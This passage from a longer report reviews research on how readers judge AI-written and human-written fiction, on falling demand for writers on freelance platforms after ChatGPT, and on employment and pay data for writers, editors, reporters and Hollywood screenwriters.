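In *Bot or not*, published in a Cambridge University Press journal in 2026, Sydney Sears and Deena Weisberg of Villanova University tested how readers' ratings of a story depend on who wrote it and who they think wrote it. In the preprint's first study, 1,498 adults read either a human-written or an AI-generated story. The researchers told half of them that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had, whether or not this was true. Readers rated the AI story as better and more absorbing, but they rated either story higher if they believed a person had written it. The AI story therefore did best when it was falsely labelled as human-written, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether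 short stories are generated by AI* (2026). In two further studies with 905 people, readers guessed a story's origin no better than chance. People who said they knew a lot about AI did better, but people who said they knew a lot about literature did not.

The higher ratings for AI stories differ from the earlier result in the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), which described ChatGPT's stories as nearly as good as those by human authors. The two studies used different stories and readers, so comparing them isn't a clean measure of progress. Readers disliked the AI label in both studies, and this dislike predates ChatGPT. In two experiments, Messingschlager and Appel (2022) found that readers became less absorbed in contemporary fiction when they thought AI had written it. The label made no difference for science fiction.

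The largest set of experiments on AI labels found a fairly small penalty in readers' ratings. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. People read the same ChatGPT text under different labels, and their ratings were on average 6.2% lower when they thought AI was involved, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Describing the AI in more human terms or presenting the work as a collaboration did not reliably reduce the penalty. Readers seemed to find AI writing less authentic. The experiments ended in June 2024, and attitudes may have changed since.

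A newer and much smaller experiment found no reliable penalty for the AI label. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) showed 254 Americans one of two stories of about 200 words by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model. The label named a human author or Claude, and some readers saw no label. The average rating out of seven was 4.72 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label. That gap of about 4% could easily be chance in a sample this small, but it is also close to the 6.2% in the larger set of experiments, so the two results are compatible.

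The label had a much stronger effect on how much work people thought had gone into the story. Readers typically guessed that the supposed human author had spent 148 minutes on it and that Claude had spent 6. Those who imagined more effort enjoyed the story more. Of the 300 people Todasco and Cesare originally recruited, 43 couldn't correctly say who the label had named, although they had seen it immediately before reading. Readers would probably be even less likely to remember a small disclosure on a book's copyright page.

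### Would readers pay for the difference?

Lower ratings reduce writers' income only if they change what people buy. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested this with small amounts of real money. They had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the acclaimed author Jason Brown about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. All 654 participants read a short biography of Brown. Half then believed he had written the story, while the other half learned that ChatGPT had.

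The story broke off in the middle. To read the ending, participants had to give up part of a 50-cent bonus or spend up to six minutes typing out a text. They first stated the most money and the most time they would give up. The researchers then drew an amount at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much gave up the amount drawn, even if they had offered more. Under these rules, people do best by stating what the ending is worth to them.

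Participants who were told that ChatGPT wrote the story rated it worse, especially for authenticity, atmosphere and literary merit. Yet they offered only 0.2 cents (about 1%) less to read the ending, and were willing to do almost exactly as much work for it. They also spent about as long reading. About 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing, and nearly two-thirds of those gave concern for writers' livelihoods as a reason. The offers made by this 37% didn't depend on the label either.

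This is bad news for writers who expect readers to pay extra for human work, but it doesn't rule out a small premium. Across the experiment, people whose ratings were one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.28 standard deviations, which at that rate would lower offers by about 1.3 cents, or between 7% and 8% of the average offer. The experiment was probably too small to detect that difference.

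The participants had also read half the story before they made an offer, so many presumably wanted to know how it ended. A shopper who sees "written by AI" on the cover might never start reading. Abel and Johnson also note that people made their offers in private, whereas some readers may buy human-written books partly to show others what they value.

### From a short passage to a book

The longest stories in these experiments were about 1,000 words, and none of the texts was a screenplay. A 450-word excerpt is less than half a percent of a 100,000-word novel. Readers can judge from it whether someone writes good sentences, but not whether the plot holds together or whether a striking turn of phrase becomes irritating with repetition. Chakrabarty and colleagues thought that the models of the time could not sustain a plot and a theme over thousands of words without human help, though they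 expected this to change. They used 2024 models, so their results are a poor guide to whether it has.

Blind tests also leave out the author's name, which is much of what an established novelist sells. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that fame gives less protection than people assume, because readers liked AI imitations of authors known for their distinctive voices. But the judges compared those imitations with imitations by MFA writers, not with original work by authors such as Margaret Atwood. The experiment is better evidence of a threat to talented writers who are not yet well known, because their names would have little influence on readers anyway.

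Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reported that authors have lost publishing deals, or had shops withdraw their books, after being accused of using AI. If most readers can't tell AI fiction from human fiction, an innocent author may struggle to disprove the accusation.

Finally, researchers paid the judges to read assigned excerpts, and most judges had to choose the one they preferred from a pair. Book buyers have to find a book first, and can decide not to buy anything. This may be one reason AI text does better in blind tests than it did among the top sellers in the Amazon sample. The prose may not be the cause of the weaker sales, since people who generate books quickly may also spend less on editing, covers and advertising.

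## Freelance writing platforms before and after ChatGPT

On marketplaces such as Upwork and Freelancer.com, a client posts a job, freelancers around the world bid for it, and the client chooses one of them. Most jobs are small, and a client who no longer needs a writer can stop posting. A fall in demand for writing should therefore appear on these platforms sooner than in payroll records. Researchers can also compare the platforms' posts, bids and payments before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

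A before-and-after comparison isn't enough to show ChatGPT's effect on writers, because the market was shrinking anyway. Zhu, Tyson and Hui (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, collected 1.83 million posts from Freelancer.com. Their totals work out to about 2,600 posts a day between January and November 2022, and about 1,900 a day from ChatGPT's release to April 2024. Posts fell by about a quarter across the platform, so a writer who lost a quarter of her jobs did no worse than the platform as a whole.

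### Comparing writers with other freelancers

The usual solution, according to the review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected group over the same period. Suppose a platform's writers won 200 jobs a month before ChatGPT and 150 afterwards, while its interior designers' jobs fell by 10%, from 100 to 90. If writing jobs had also fallen by 10%, the writers would have won 180. The estimated effect of ChatGPT is therefore a loss of 30 writing jobs a month, or about 17%.

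This is correct only if writing jobs would have followed the same trend as interior design jobs without ChatGPT. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the two groups moved together before the release. The method also assumes that ChatGPT didn't affect the comparison group. Suppose the designers would have stayed at 100 jobs without it. If ChatGPT caused their drop to 90, its true effect on writers was a 25% loss, and the method understates it. If clients instead spent their savings on design and the designers rose to 110 jobs, the method would overstate the writers' loss as 32%.

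Using this method, Zhu and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's release added about 750 AI-related posts a day on Freelancer.com, although the actual number rose only from about 15 a day to 29. The estimate is misleading because they compared posts that involved generative AI with all other posts, and nearly all of the 750 comes from the fall in those other posts.

### Fewer jobs for writers

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2023) uses the public work histories of 92,547 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023 to compare writers, proofreaders and copy-editors with freelancers in occupations less exposed to generative AI. The two groups had followed similar trends before ChatGPT's release. Afterward, the writing group's monthly jobs fell by 2% and its monthly earnings by 5.2% relative to the others, and the gap widened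 over the following months. A revised version (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) reports the same percentages with 79,322 freelancers.

Good writers were no safer than mediocre ones. Hui and colleagues divided freelancers by past jobs, past earnings, skill level, success rate, hourly rate and whether they had Upwork's "Top Rated" badge, and found that none of these reduced the losses. Writers with above-median past earnings lost a further 1.2% of their jobs, although the evidence for that difference is weak. One possible reason is that weaker writers gain more from using ChatGPT, as they did in Noy and Zhang's experiment. Another is that established freelancers kept charging more after a nearly free substitute arrived. Hui and colleagues couldn't tell which mattered more because they didn't know who was using AI.

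Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) measured demand more directly, by counting the jobs that clients posted on a leading platform between July 2021 and July 2023. According to Hasan, they found that eight months after ChatGPT came out, posts for the writing and coding jobs that are easiest to automate had fallen 21% relative to posts for jobs that involve more manual work. Posts for writing alone fell by about 30%.

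Teutloff and colleagues (2025), whose results appear in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), found that demand for writing and translation fell, most sharply for short-term work. This makes sense because a client can check a 200-word product description in a minute and loses little if it is dull. Teutloff and colleagues also found falling demand for novices, but in fields that AI complements, such as machine-learning programming, where skilled freelancers gained, so this isn't direct evidence about beginners in writing. But newcomers often get their first review from a small job, so losing these jobs may hurt them more than it hurts established writers.

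Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, looked at competition as well as demand. They sorted 1.6 million jobs from September 2021 to August 2023 into 1,082 small markets by the skills clients asked for, and compared markets more and less exposed to LLMs. In the more exposed markets, posts fell by 22.1%, bids by 16.8% and the value of completed contracts by 31.5%. (They read these percentages directly from logarithms, which slightly exaggerates large falls, so the 31.5% should be 27%.) Since bids fell by less than posts, each remaining job attracted about 14% more bids.

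Much of the extra competition was in programming, which ChatGPT had made easier for freelancers to enter. In the other exposed markets, which include writing, job posts and bids both fell by about 24%, and bids per job rose by about 8%. Writers who kept looking for work therefore faced somewhat more competition for each job, but the main problem was that there were fewer jobs.

Liu and colleagues also followed individual freelancers who had earned money before ChatGPT and worked only in exposed markets. Those who kept freelancing without moving towards programming lost 20.8% of their monthly contract value, or about $1,230 a year. Those who did move had no significant loss. However, highly rated freelancers did most of the moving and might have coped better anyway, so not every copywriter could necessarily have avoided the loss by learning to code.

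### Why 2%, 5% and 30% can all be right

Hui and colleagues measured what happened to individual freelancers, whereas Demirci and colleagues measured client demand. Demand can fall by more than the work of each remaining freelancer. If posts fell by 30% and a fifth of the writers gave up, the remaining four-fifths would share 70% of the work, and each would lose only 12.5% on average. Hui and colleagues could include only people who still had a profile in April 2023, so their data left out anyone who had already closed their account.

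*AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) measured both the total number of filled jobs and the number of jobs per writer on one platform, using freelance construction designers as the comparison group. In professional and business writing, the total fell by about 24%, but jobs per writer fell by only about 8%.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Comparison group | Data end | Main result |
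|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Jobs and earnings per writer | Less exposed occupations | April 2023 | Jobs −2%, earnings −5.2% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Posts by clients | Manual-intensive work | July 2023 | Writing posts about −30% |
| Liu and colleagues | Posts and contract value in exposed markets, including programming | Less exposed markets | August 2023 | Posts −22.1%, value −31.5% |
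| Qiao and colleagues | Filled writing jobs, and jobs per writer | Construction design | October 2023 | Filled jobs −24%, jobs per writer −8% |

The 2% figure is also misleading if read as a percentage. Freelancers in the Upwork sample started no job at all in about 82% of months, and a percentage change from zero is undefined. Hui and colleagues therefore used the inverse hyperbolic sine, a formula that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but leaves numbers close to zero almost unchanged. For someone who gets a job every few months, a fall of 0.02 on this scale is closer to losing 0.02 of a job each month than to losing 2% of their jobs.

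Their more detailed estimates are easier to interpret. A writer's chance of starting any job in a given month fell by about 10%, and writers who did find work started about 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these imply that the average number of jobs started per writer fell by about 14% (0.90 × 0.953 ≈ 0.86), which is much closer to the other studies' estimates than 2% is.

Months with no earnings complicate the earnings figures too. Qiao and colleagues' estimate for writers' earnings converts to a fall of about 32%, but it shouldn't be read as a 32% fall in dollars, because it depends heavily on how many more months writers spent without any work.

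Timing accounts for some of the remaining gap. When Liu and colleagues looked at the exposed markets alone, posts dropped by about 10% immediately and then by nearly 5% more each month. A study that stopped in April 2023 would have missed much of this decline. Together, the estimates suggest that clients on these platforms bought about a quarter less writing in ChatGPT's first year than they otherwise would have, and that each writer who stayed lost a smaller share of their work.

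Orders for writing on freelance platforms shrank, which is early evidence against the hope that cheaper writing would bring in enough extra orders to keep writers busy. However, Hui and colleagues found that high-quality freelancers had not cut their prices significantly, so this decline may not show how clients would respond to much cheaper human writing.

### The inflection point

On the platform that Qiao and colleagues studied, web developers' jobs rose by 6.4% while writers' jobs fell. They use a model to explain how ChatGPT could have caused both changes.

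In the model, *n* freelancers sell identical work, and AI can do a share *a* of the tasks in each job. This reduces a freelancer's cost per job from *c* to (1 − *a*)*c*. It also reduces the most that any client would pay, *S*(*a*), because some clients start using AI instead. The price of a job is *S*(*a*) minus *b* times the total number of jobs that freelancers supply. If each freelancer chooses the most profitable amount of work given what the others are doing, each completes

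*q* = [*S*(*a*) − (1 − *a*)*c*] ÷ [*b*(*n* + 1)]

jobs and earns a profit of *bq*². Better AI helps freelancers as long as it reduces their costs by more than it reduces *S*(*a*). The inflection point is where the two reductions are equal. Beyond it, every improvement in AI costs freelancers work and profit.

For example, suppose there are nine freelancers, *c* is $40, *b* is 1 and *S*(*a*) is 100 − 60*a*². Without AI, each freelancer completes 6 jobs. This number peaks at about 6.7 when AI can do a third of the tasks, then falls to 6 when AI can do two-thirds and to 4 when AI can do everything. There is only one peak because Qiao and colleagues assume that clients leave faster and faster as AI improves. They argue this is realistic because clients recommend AI to one another and companies develop specialised tools for it.

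The model predicts that as AI improves, an occupation that has been gaining work can start to lose it, but one that has been losing work will not start to gain it. Qiao and colleagues tested this by treating the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 as a second improvement and estimating the effects of both improvements in 13 occupations. Business writers' jobs fell by about 4% after each release. Financial planners' jobs rose by about 10% after the first and fell by about 3% after the second. Marketing strategists' jobs rose both times. No occupation lost work at first and then gained it.

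The test wasn't demanding, because only the three of the 13 occupations that lost work at first (translation, business writing, and language tutoring and interpretation) could have contradicted the prediction. The estimate for the first release also relies on about ten weeks of data, because Qiao and colleagues left out November and December 2022. If many clients waited until April to try ChatGPT, the delay would look like an effect of GPT-4.

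Some of the estimated gains also seem too large for ChatGPT to have caused. Relative to construction designers, photographers' earnings rose by about 177% and marketing strategists' by about 249%. The many months with zero earnings may have inflated these numbers, or construction designers' earnings may have fallen for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. In that case, writers' true losses would be larger than estimated.

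Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't identify an occupation's inflection point in advance. But it clearly predicts that if ChatGPT had already passed the inflection point for writing, better AI models would have made things worse for writers in the years after 2023.

### When anyone can write a good application

Freelancers also use writing to get hired, and this affects who gets the remaining jobs. Before LLMs, tailoring an application to a particular job took time. Able freelancers could do it more easily and had more reason to bother, so clients could treat the effort as a sign of ability, which economists call a signal. If a chatbot can tailor an application in seconds, everyone can send one, and clients can learn very little from it.

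Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. They had an LLM score how closely each application matched the job post, and used click records to measure how long the freelancer had spent on it. Before LLMs became common, an application that was one standard deviation more tailored improved the freelancer's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Clients had good reason to value tailoring, because it predicted effort, and effort predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job successfully.

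After ChatGPT's release, clients became much less willing to pay more for freelancers who sent tailored applications, and tailoring no longer predicted success. In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced its own AI tool for writing applications. Among applications written with it, the more tailored ones generally took less effort.

Galdin and Silbert estimated how this affects hiring by building a model of the market from pre-LLM data and simulating it without written signals. In the simulation, clients hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average pay fell by 5%, and the share of posted jobs that led to a hire fell by 1.5%. Able freelancers were hired less because they tended to have higher costs and couldn't easily justify charging more without a signal. Clients could tell little about ability from profiles, since ratings and other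 visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

These hiring figures come from a simulation of coding jobs, so they can't be applied directly to writers. The problem could be worse for writers, because a well-written application used to be a sample of their work. But established writers can point to published articles, which may be more convincing than any letter. The loss of applications as a signal of skill might also help explain why experience did so little to protect translators. In Qiao and colleagues' data, experienced translators lost about 14% of their jobs and less experienced ones about 4%.

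### Could something else explain the fall?

The slump after the pandemic would distort these results only if it hit writing harder than the comparison work at around the time ChatGPT came out. Liu and colleagues checked for seasonal patterns by pretending that ChatGPT had appeared a year earlier, on 30 November 2021, and found no effect. Hui and colleagues compared writers with themselves in the same months of the previous year, and often found larger losses. But that comparison doesn't remove the effect of a general slump, which may explain the larger losses.

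Image generators offer another check, because they arrived in the spring and summer of 2022 and affected different people. Hui and colleagues found that designers' and artists' jobs fell by 2.1% and their earnings by 5.2%, almost exactly the same as for writers. Demirci and colleagues found a 17% fall in posts for image work. A general slump would be unlikely to hit artists in one season and writers in another. However, Liu and colleagues found no significant effect on image-related markets, which weakens this evidence.

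Cuts in marketing budgets could also explain the fall in writing jobs. Companies buy a lot of blog posts and product pages as marketing, so comparing writers with construction designers wouldn't remove the effect of a bad year for advertising. But filled jobs in marketing and brand strategy rose by about 6% on the platform where filled writing jobs fell by 24%. If companies had been spending less on marketing, they would probably have hired fewer strategists too.

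Clients might also have left the platforms and hired writers directly. Hui and colleagues couldn't see work done elsewhere. They cite a 2017 paper by the economist John Horton as evidence that freelancers rarely used several platforms and that online hiring was not a close substitute for ordinary hiring. That evidence is old, and remote work has become far more common since. Still, clients had always been able to leave, and it isn't clear why so many more clients who wanted writing would have done so just after ChatGPT's release.

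The comparison groups are the weakest part of these studies. Hui and colleagues argue that ChatGPT probably harmed their comparison occupations a little, which would make the true effect on writers larger than their estimate. This holds only if those occupations did lose work. If clients moved money from writing to web development, as Qiao and colleagues' results allow, the true effect would be smaller than the estimate. The researchers chose quite different comparison groups and all found losses, which is reassuring, but the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that writers lost work.

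### Content writing in 2025 and 2026

The estimates in the table all end in 2023, before the models that clients use now. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, by Chin, Kala and colleagues at OpenAI and Upwork (2026), reports more recent figures. Both companies would benefit from reassuring results, which makes the figures for writing more striking.

Content writing, which includes blog posts, articles and scripts, fell from 1.84% of Upwork posts in the first half of 2025 to 1.27% in the first half of 2026, a drop of about 31%. The share of professional and business writing fell from about 0.51% to 0.41%. Sales copywriting and editing are separate categories, and neither was among the 15 largest declines, so neither share fell by more than about 0.1 percentage points. That could still be a large proportion of a small category.

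A falling share doesn't always mean fewer jobs, because other categories may be growing. Mobile development, for instance, gained 2.27 percentage points in the same year. But if the number of content-writing posts had stayed the same, total Upwork posts would have had to rise by about 45% to reduce content writing's share that much.

The decline is steeper over a longer period. Chin and colleagues report that content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025. They also report that content writing's share of ChatGPT use in early 2025 was roughly three times its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. It accounts for 14.5% of the personal and work-related ChatGPT conversations they sampled, so it probably made up nearly 5% of Upwork posts in early 2023. If so, its share of posts has fallen by almost three-quarters in three years.

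This fits the inflection-point model, but Chin and colleagues didn't estimate ChatGPT's effect, and they warn against a simple story of substitution. For each of 63 kinds of work, they compared its share of ChatGPT use with its share of Upwork posts. Of these, 43 changed as substitution would predict: those relatively common in ChatGPT lost share on Upwork, and those relatively uncommon gained it. The other 20 went the opposite way. Substitution is still the most natural explanation for content writing, given how much of it people now do in ChatGPT.

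New kinds of AI work haven't obviously made up for the loss. Among Upwork posts that involved AI, the share of tasks for AI-generated written content fell between 2023 and 2025, while the shares for video production and marketing automation rose. AI-related projects had budgets about 52% higher than other projects in the same category and month. Most of the difference seems to come from bigger projects, because hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher, while freelancers on hourly contracts worked about 41% more hours. Writers who can also edit video or run a marketing campaign might benefit from this work, but those who only write articles probably won't.

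Clients rarely insist on human work. Zhu and colleagues' keyword search found only 135 posts that ruled out generative AI among the 960,000 they collected after ChatGPT's release. Other clients may have assumed that a person would do the writing without saying so.

Freelance platforms handle a small and unusual share of the world's professional writing. The average freelancer in Hui and colleagues' 2023 sample earned $171 a month on Upwork, and only 16% lived in the United States. On the platform that Liu and colleagues studied, 92% of freelancers came from developing economies. Losing a fifth of their platform income would seriously hurt some of these freelancers. A salaried copywriter in Chicago is in a different position because she also talks to clients, plans campaigns and checks facts, and her employer can't stop paying for only the part of her job that ChatGPT can do.

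## Employment and pay records, nationally and in Hollywood

Salaried writers don't appear in freelance-platform data, but governments survey their employers, and payroll companies record their hiring and pay. Hollywood writers also report their earnings to their guild, which uses the figures to calculate dues. These records cover better-paid work than the platforms do, and some run into 2026. However, they rarely include a good comparison group, so it is easier to see that writers lost work than to tell why.

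### Writers, editors and reporters in the official figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) divides most professional writers into three occupations. "Writers and authors" includes novelists, copywriters and screenwriters, while editors and reporters each have their own category. The figures below come from BLS's *Writers and Authors*, *Editors*, and *News Analysts, Reporters, and Journalists*, except reporters' pay, which comes from a newer BLS summary.

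| Occupation | Jobs | Self-employed | Median pay, May 2025 | Projected change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 140,300 (2025) | 65% | $76,910 | None by 2035 |
| Editors | 105,000 (2025) | 9% | $77,920 | −1% by 2035 |
| Reporters | 49,300 (2024) | 16% | $62,200 | −4% by 2034 |

All three medians are well above the $50,980 for American workers as a whole. But the pay figures exclude the self-employed, who are included in the job counts and hold about 91,000 of the 140,300 jobs for writers and authors. If novelists and freelance copywriters lost half their income, the $76,910 median would not change.

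Changes in median pay are also hard to interpret. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the median rose by 6.4% for writers and authors, 3.5% for editors and 3.2% for reporters, compared with 3.0% for all workers. But a median also rises when employers cut their lowest-paid jobs, and the median for writers and authors had fallen by 1.9% the year before. In May 2024, median pay for reporters was $46,640 at newspapers and $77,460 at streaming services, social networks and other online media. If newspapers shed reporters while online outlets hire them, the overall median rises even if nobody gets a raise.

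Technical writers, who produce manuals and instructions, did worse than the other groups. Their median pay fell by 1.4%, to $90,390.

The bureau used to project 4% growth in jobs for writers and authors between 2022 and 2032. It now expects no growth between 2025 and 2035, and says AI will dampen demand. It attributes the outlook for editors to the decline of print newspapers and magazines, though it thinks people who read for pleasure may keep book editors in work. In August 2025, it attributed the outlook for reporters to falling advertising revenue and mergers between news organisations.

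These projections aren't much of a guide to how many jobs AI will take. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) says that generative AI may limit demand for some arts and media jobs, but its method assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. The bureau warns that the method probably won't give reasonable results if progress is much faster. It could in principle assume faster productivity growth in some industries than in others, but says it has no data on which to base the differences. That is a defensible choice for a statistical agency, but it means that the projected −1% for editors doesn't account for much faster progress, which is what worries editors most.

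### Junior employees and job advertisements

An employer can respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone. This hardly affects total employment at first, but payroll records that include each employee's age can reveal it.

In August 2025, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They compared occupations more and less exposed to AI within the same firms, so that firm-wide layoffs in a bad year would not distort the result. After generative AI came into wide use, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Pay hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly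 use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist their own work.

This is what one would expect if software were taking over the menial work that beginners used to do in return for training. However, the study's clearest examples are software developers and customer service staff, and it doesn't single out writers. Payroll records also leave out freelancers and book authors. The study therefore makes the apprenticeship argument more plausible in general, but it can't show how many junior copywriters failed to find a first job.

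Job advertisements indicate what employers want from the writers they still hire. Schubert analysed nearly all full-time jobs advertised online in the United States in *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026). In the year to September 2024, 6.1% of advertisements for technical writers mentioned generative AI, compared with about 0.1% of all advertisements at the average firm. The share was 16% for remote technical-writing jobs.

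A job advertisement that mentions AI might be for someone who can draft manuals with an LLM or for someone to write the manual for an AI product. Advertisements also don't show which staff use a chatbot on their own initiative, and employers don't advertise jobs they have decided software can do entirely.

Remote work itself may explain some of the higher share among remote jobs. Schubert estimates that when local labour-market pressure made a firm's remote share for an occupation 10 percentage points higher in 2021 and 2022, the share of its later advertisements mentioning generative AI rose by about 0.7 points. This is possibly because remote teams already keep their work in digital files and divide it into separate pieces, which are easier to give to software. If so, jobs will change earlier for writers who work from home than for those in an office. The data end too soon to show whether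 employers then needed fewer remote writers.

### More than 200,000 lost creative jobs

The economics writer Joseph Politano calculated in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026) that American creative industries had lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Film and television lost more than 100,000, nearly a third of that industry's jobs, and written publishing lost more than 70,000. Media job losses had previously been this deep and long only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, and there is no general recession now.

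Politano is cautious about attributing job losses to AI. Media companies don't like to discuss their use of AI, partly because the public might object and partly because it could weaken their copyrights. But every digital part of the industry is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is growing at a healthy pace, which he considers perhaps the clearest evidence of AI's influence.

The contrast rules out a general cut in Americans' entertainment spending, which would probably have hurt concerts and theatres too. It is much less useful for distinguishing AI from the other causes he mentions, which are mergers in Hollywood, production moving abroad and competition from people who post on social media, because these also hurt film, television and publishing more than live events. Someone who watches YouTube instead of a television series may still go to concerts. A studio can shoot a film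 in Hungary, but a theatre in Chicago has to hire people in Chicago.

In the same article, Politano describes an earlier example of this in music, where file-sharing and then streaming reduced the value of recordings, so musicians came to depend on longer tours and bigger venues. That shift was well under way two decades before ChatGPT. In-person entertainment was also still recovering from the pandemic in 2022, which makes its growth since then look stronger.

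Trends within each sector are more informative. Publishing's recent losses partly continue a decades-long decline. Newspapers lost about 24,000 jobs between 2022 and 2025, roughly a third of publishing's losses and almost exactly what their earlier trend predicted. The downturns in broadcasting, streaming and graphic design are harder to attribute to earlier trends, because employment in those sectors had been fairly stable. Graphic design probably offers the strongest evidence that AI has reduced employment, since a client can use an image generator instead of hiring a designer.

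Few of the people who lost these jobs were writers. Only 6,835 writers reported income to the guild in 2022, according to TheWrap. Even if all of them had stopped working, they would have made up less than 7% of the jobs lost in film and television. Finding out what happened to screenwriters requires the guild's own records.

### Fewer series, fewer writers

Television writing jobs fell by 42% in one year, from 3,138 in the 2022–23 season to 1,819 in 2023–24, while ChatGPT was spreading quickly. The WGA also counted the series that employed these writers, which makes it possible to check whether the two are connected.

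| Season | Series | Writing jobs | Jobs per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 345 | 3,011 | 8.7 |
| 2019–20 | 345 | 2,722 | 7.9 |
| 2022–23 | 362 | 3,138 | 8.7 |
| 2023–24 | 228 | 1,819 | 8.0 |

The number of series fell by 37%. If the remaining 228 series had each employed as many writers as series did the year before, there would have been about 1,980 jobs. The drop in series therefore accounts for about 1,160 of the 1,319 lost jobs, or 88%. Smaller writing staffs account for the other 160. (If the missing series would have had the smaller staffs too, the share falls to 81%.)

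Even those 160 jobs are a high estimate of AI's effect inside writers' rooms. The average series had slightly fewer writers in 2019–20 than in 2023–24, so staffs can get this small without LLMs. AI is also unlikely to have eliminated jobs this early by leading studios to make fewer series. The 2023–24 season covers programmes that aired from September 2023 to August 2024, and writers had finished some of them before the strike began in May 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release.

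The jobs lost at each level don't point to AI either. If studios had been giving beginners' work to software, junior writers should have lost far more jobs than senior writers. Junior jobs fell by 46%, slightly more than mid-level jobs (42%) and senior jobs (40%). If junior jobs had fallen at the average rate, only 32 more would have survived. Their share of all television writing jobs slipped from 26% to 25%.

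Studios also kept hiring beginners after that season. By April 2025, the guild had counted at least 380 junior positions on later series and in development rooms, where writers plan a show before the studio decides whether to make it. That total can't be compared with the earlier ones, which leave out development rooms for shows that never aired.

### The strike and what came after it

The writers' strike lasted 148 days in 2023. Writers' total earnings fell by $603 million, or about 32%, to $1.29 billion, and the number of writers working fell by 19.5% to 5,501, TheWrap reported. The guild blamed the declines on both the strike and a contraction in the industry.

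The previous strike, which lasted 100 days in 2007 and 2008, suggests how much of the 32% drop the latest strike caused. *Times are tough for screenwriters, WGA figures show*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that writers' earnings fell 18% in 2008 and the number working fell 10%, to 4,163. TheWrap puts the drop in earnings at 15%, perhaps because some writers reported their income late. If losses grow in proportion to a strike's length, a 148-day strike would cost writers between 22% and 27% of a year's earnings, which is most of the 32%. This estimate is rough because part of the earlier strike fell in 2007, and by late 2008 a recession was also leading studios to make fewer films and series.

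Work did not recover after the strike ended, which suggests the strike was not the main problem. In the guild's latest count, 27% fewer members had any earnings in 2025 than at the peak three years earlier, according to WorldPing's *TV & Film Scribes Aren’t Spinning A Tale This Time*, which summarizes a Deadline report. About 5,000 writers had earnings in 2025, some 500 fewer than in the year of the strike. Writers' upfront earnings (their pay before residuals) were 24.5% lower, according to *Конец потокового Клондайка*, an article on the Russian trade site Фильм Про that recounts Variety's report on the same figures.

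Total earnings fell slightly less than the number of writers, so the average writer who still had work earned about as much as in 2022. Freelance copywriters who compete with chatbots tend to face pressure on their fees, but these figures show no similar effect. The guild's minimums may be one reason. Another may be that the writers who dropped out had been earning the least, which would have kept the average up.

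WGA's *Employment Data Sheds a Light on Contraction's Impact* (2025) attributes the longer slump in work to the end of the streaming boom and the decline of cable television. This explanation carries some weight because the guild had spent months on strike partly over AI and would have had strong reason to blame AI if it had been costing members their jobs.

Job losses across Hollywood support the guild's view. The number of working writers fell by 27% between 2022 and 2025, while film and television jobs in general fell by nearly a third in the four years to 2026. If AI had been the main cause, employment should have fallen much more among writers than in the rest of the industry, because an LLM can draft a scene but can't drive a truck or hang a light.

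The comparison could hide a smaller effect, though. Filming in Los Angeles dropped by 16% in 2025, according to TheWrap. When a studio shoots a series in Canada, Los Angeles camera crews lose the work, but the writers may stay in Los Angeles under a guild contract. Moving production abroad should therefore hurt crews more than writers. If it accounts for a large part of the crews' losses, something else must have hit writers unusually hard. AI is one candidate, but a weaker one because the guild's 2023 contract limits how studios can use it in place of writers.

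A count of series and writers for 2025–26 would help settle this. If the average series still employs about eight writers, AI is unlikely to have replaced many people in writers' rooms. Cancelled series would not easily explain a drop to five or six, though shorter seasons could explain part of it.

### The same number of films, fewer screenwriters

An effect of AI would be easiest to miss in film. The number of screenwriters working in the first three quarters of the year fell by 15% between 2022 and 2024, from 1,947 to 1,651, according to the WGA. Their combined earnings fell by 6%, from $357 million to $334 million. Lower output does not explain these declines, since studios released 198 films under guild contracts in 2022 and 197 in 2024.

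The number of releases is a poor guide to how much writing studios were buying, because a film that opened in 2024 might have had its first draft several years earlier. Studios that were planning to make fewer films in 2026 would already have been ordering fewer scripts. Similarly, when DVD sales collapsed, studios concentrated on expensive franchise films, and screenwriters' employment was depressed from 2008 to 2015, according to the guild report that the Los Angeles Times covered in 2023.

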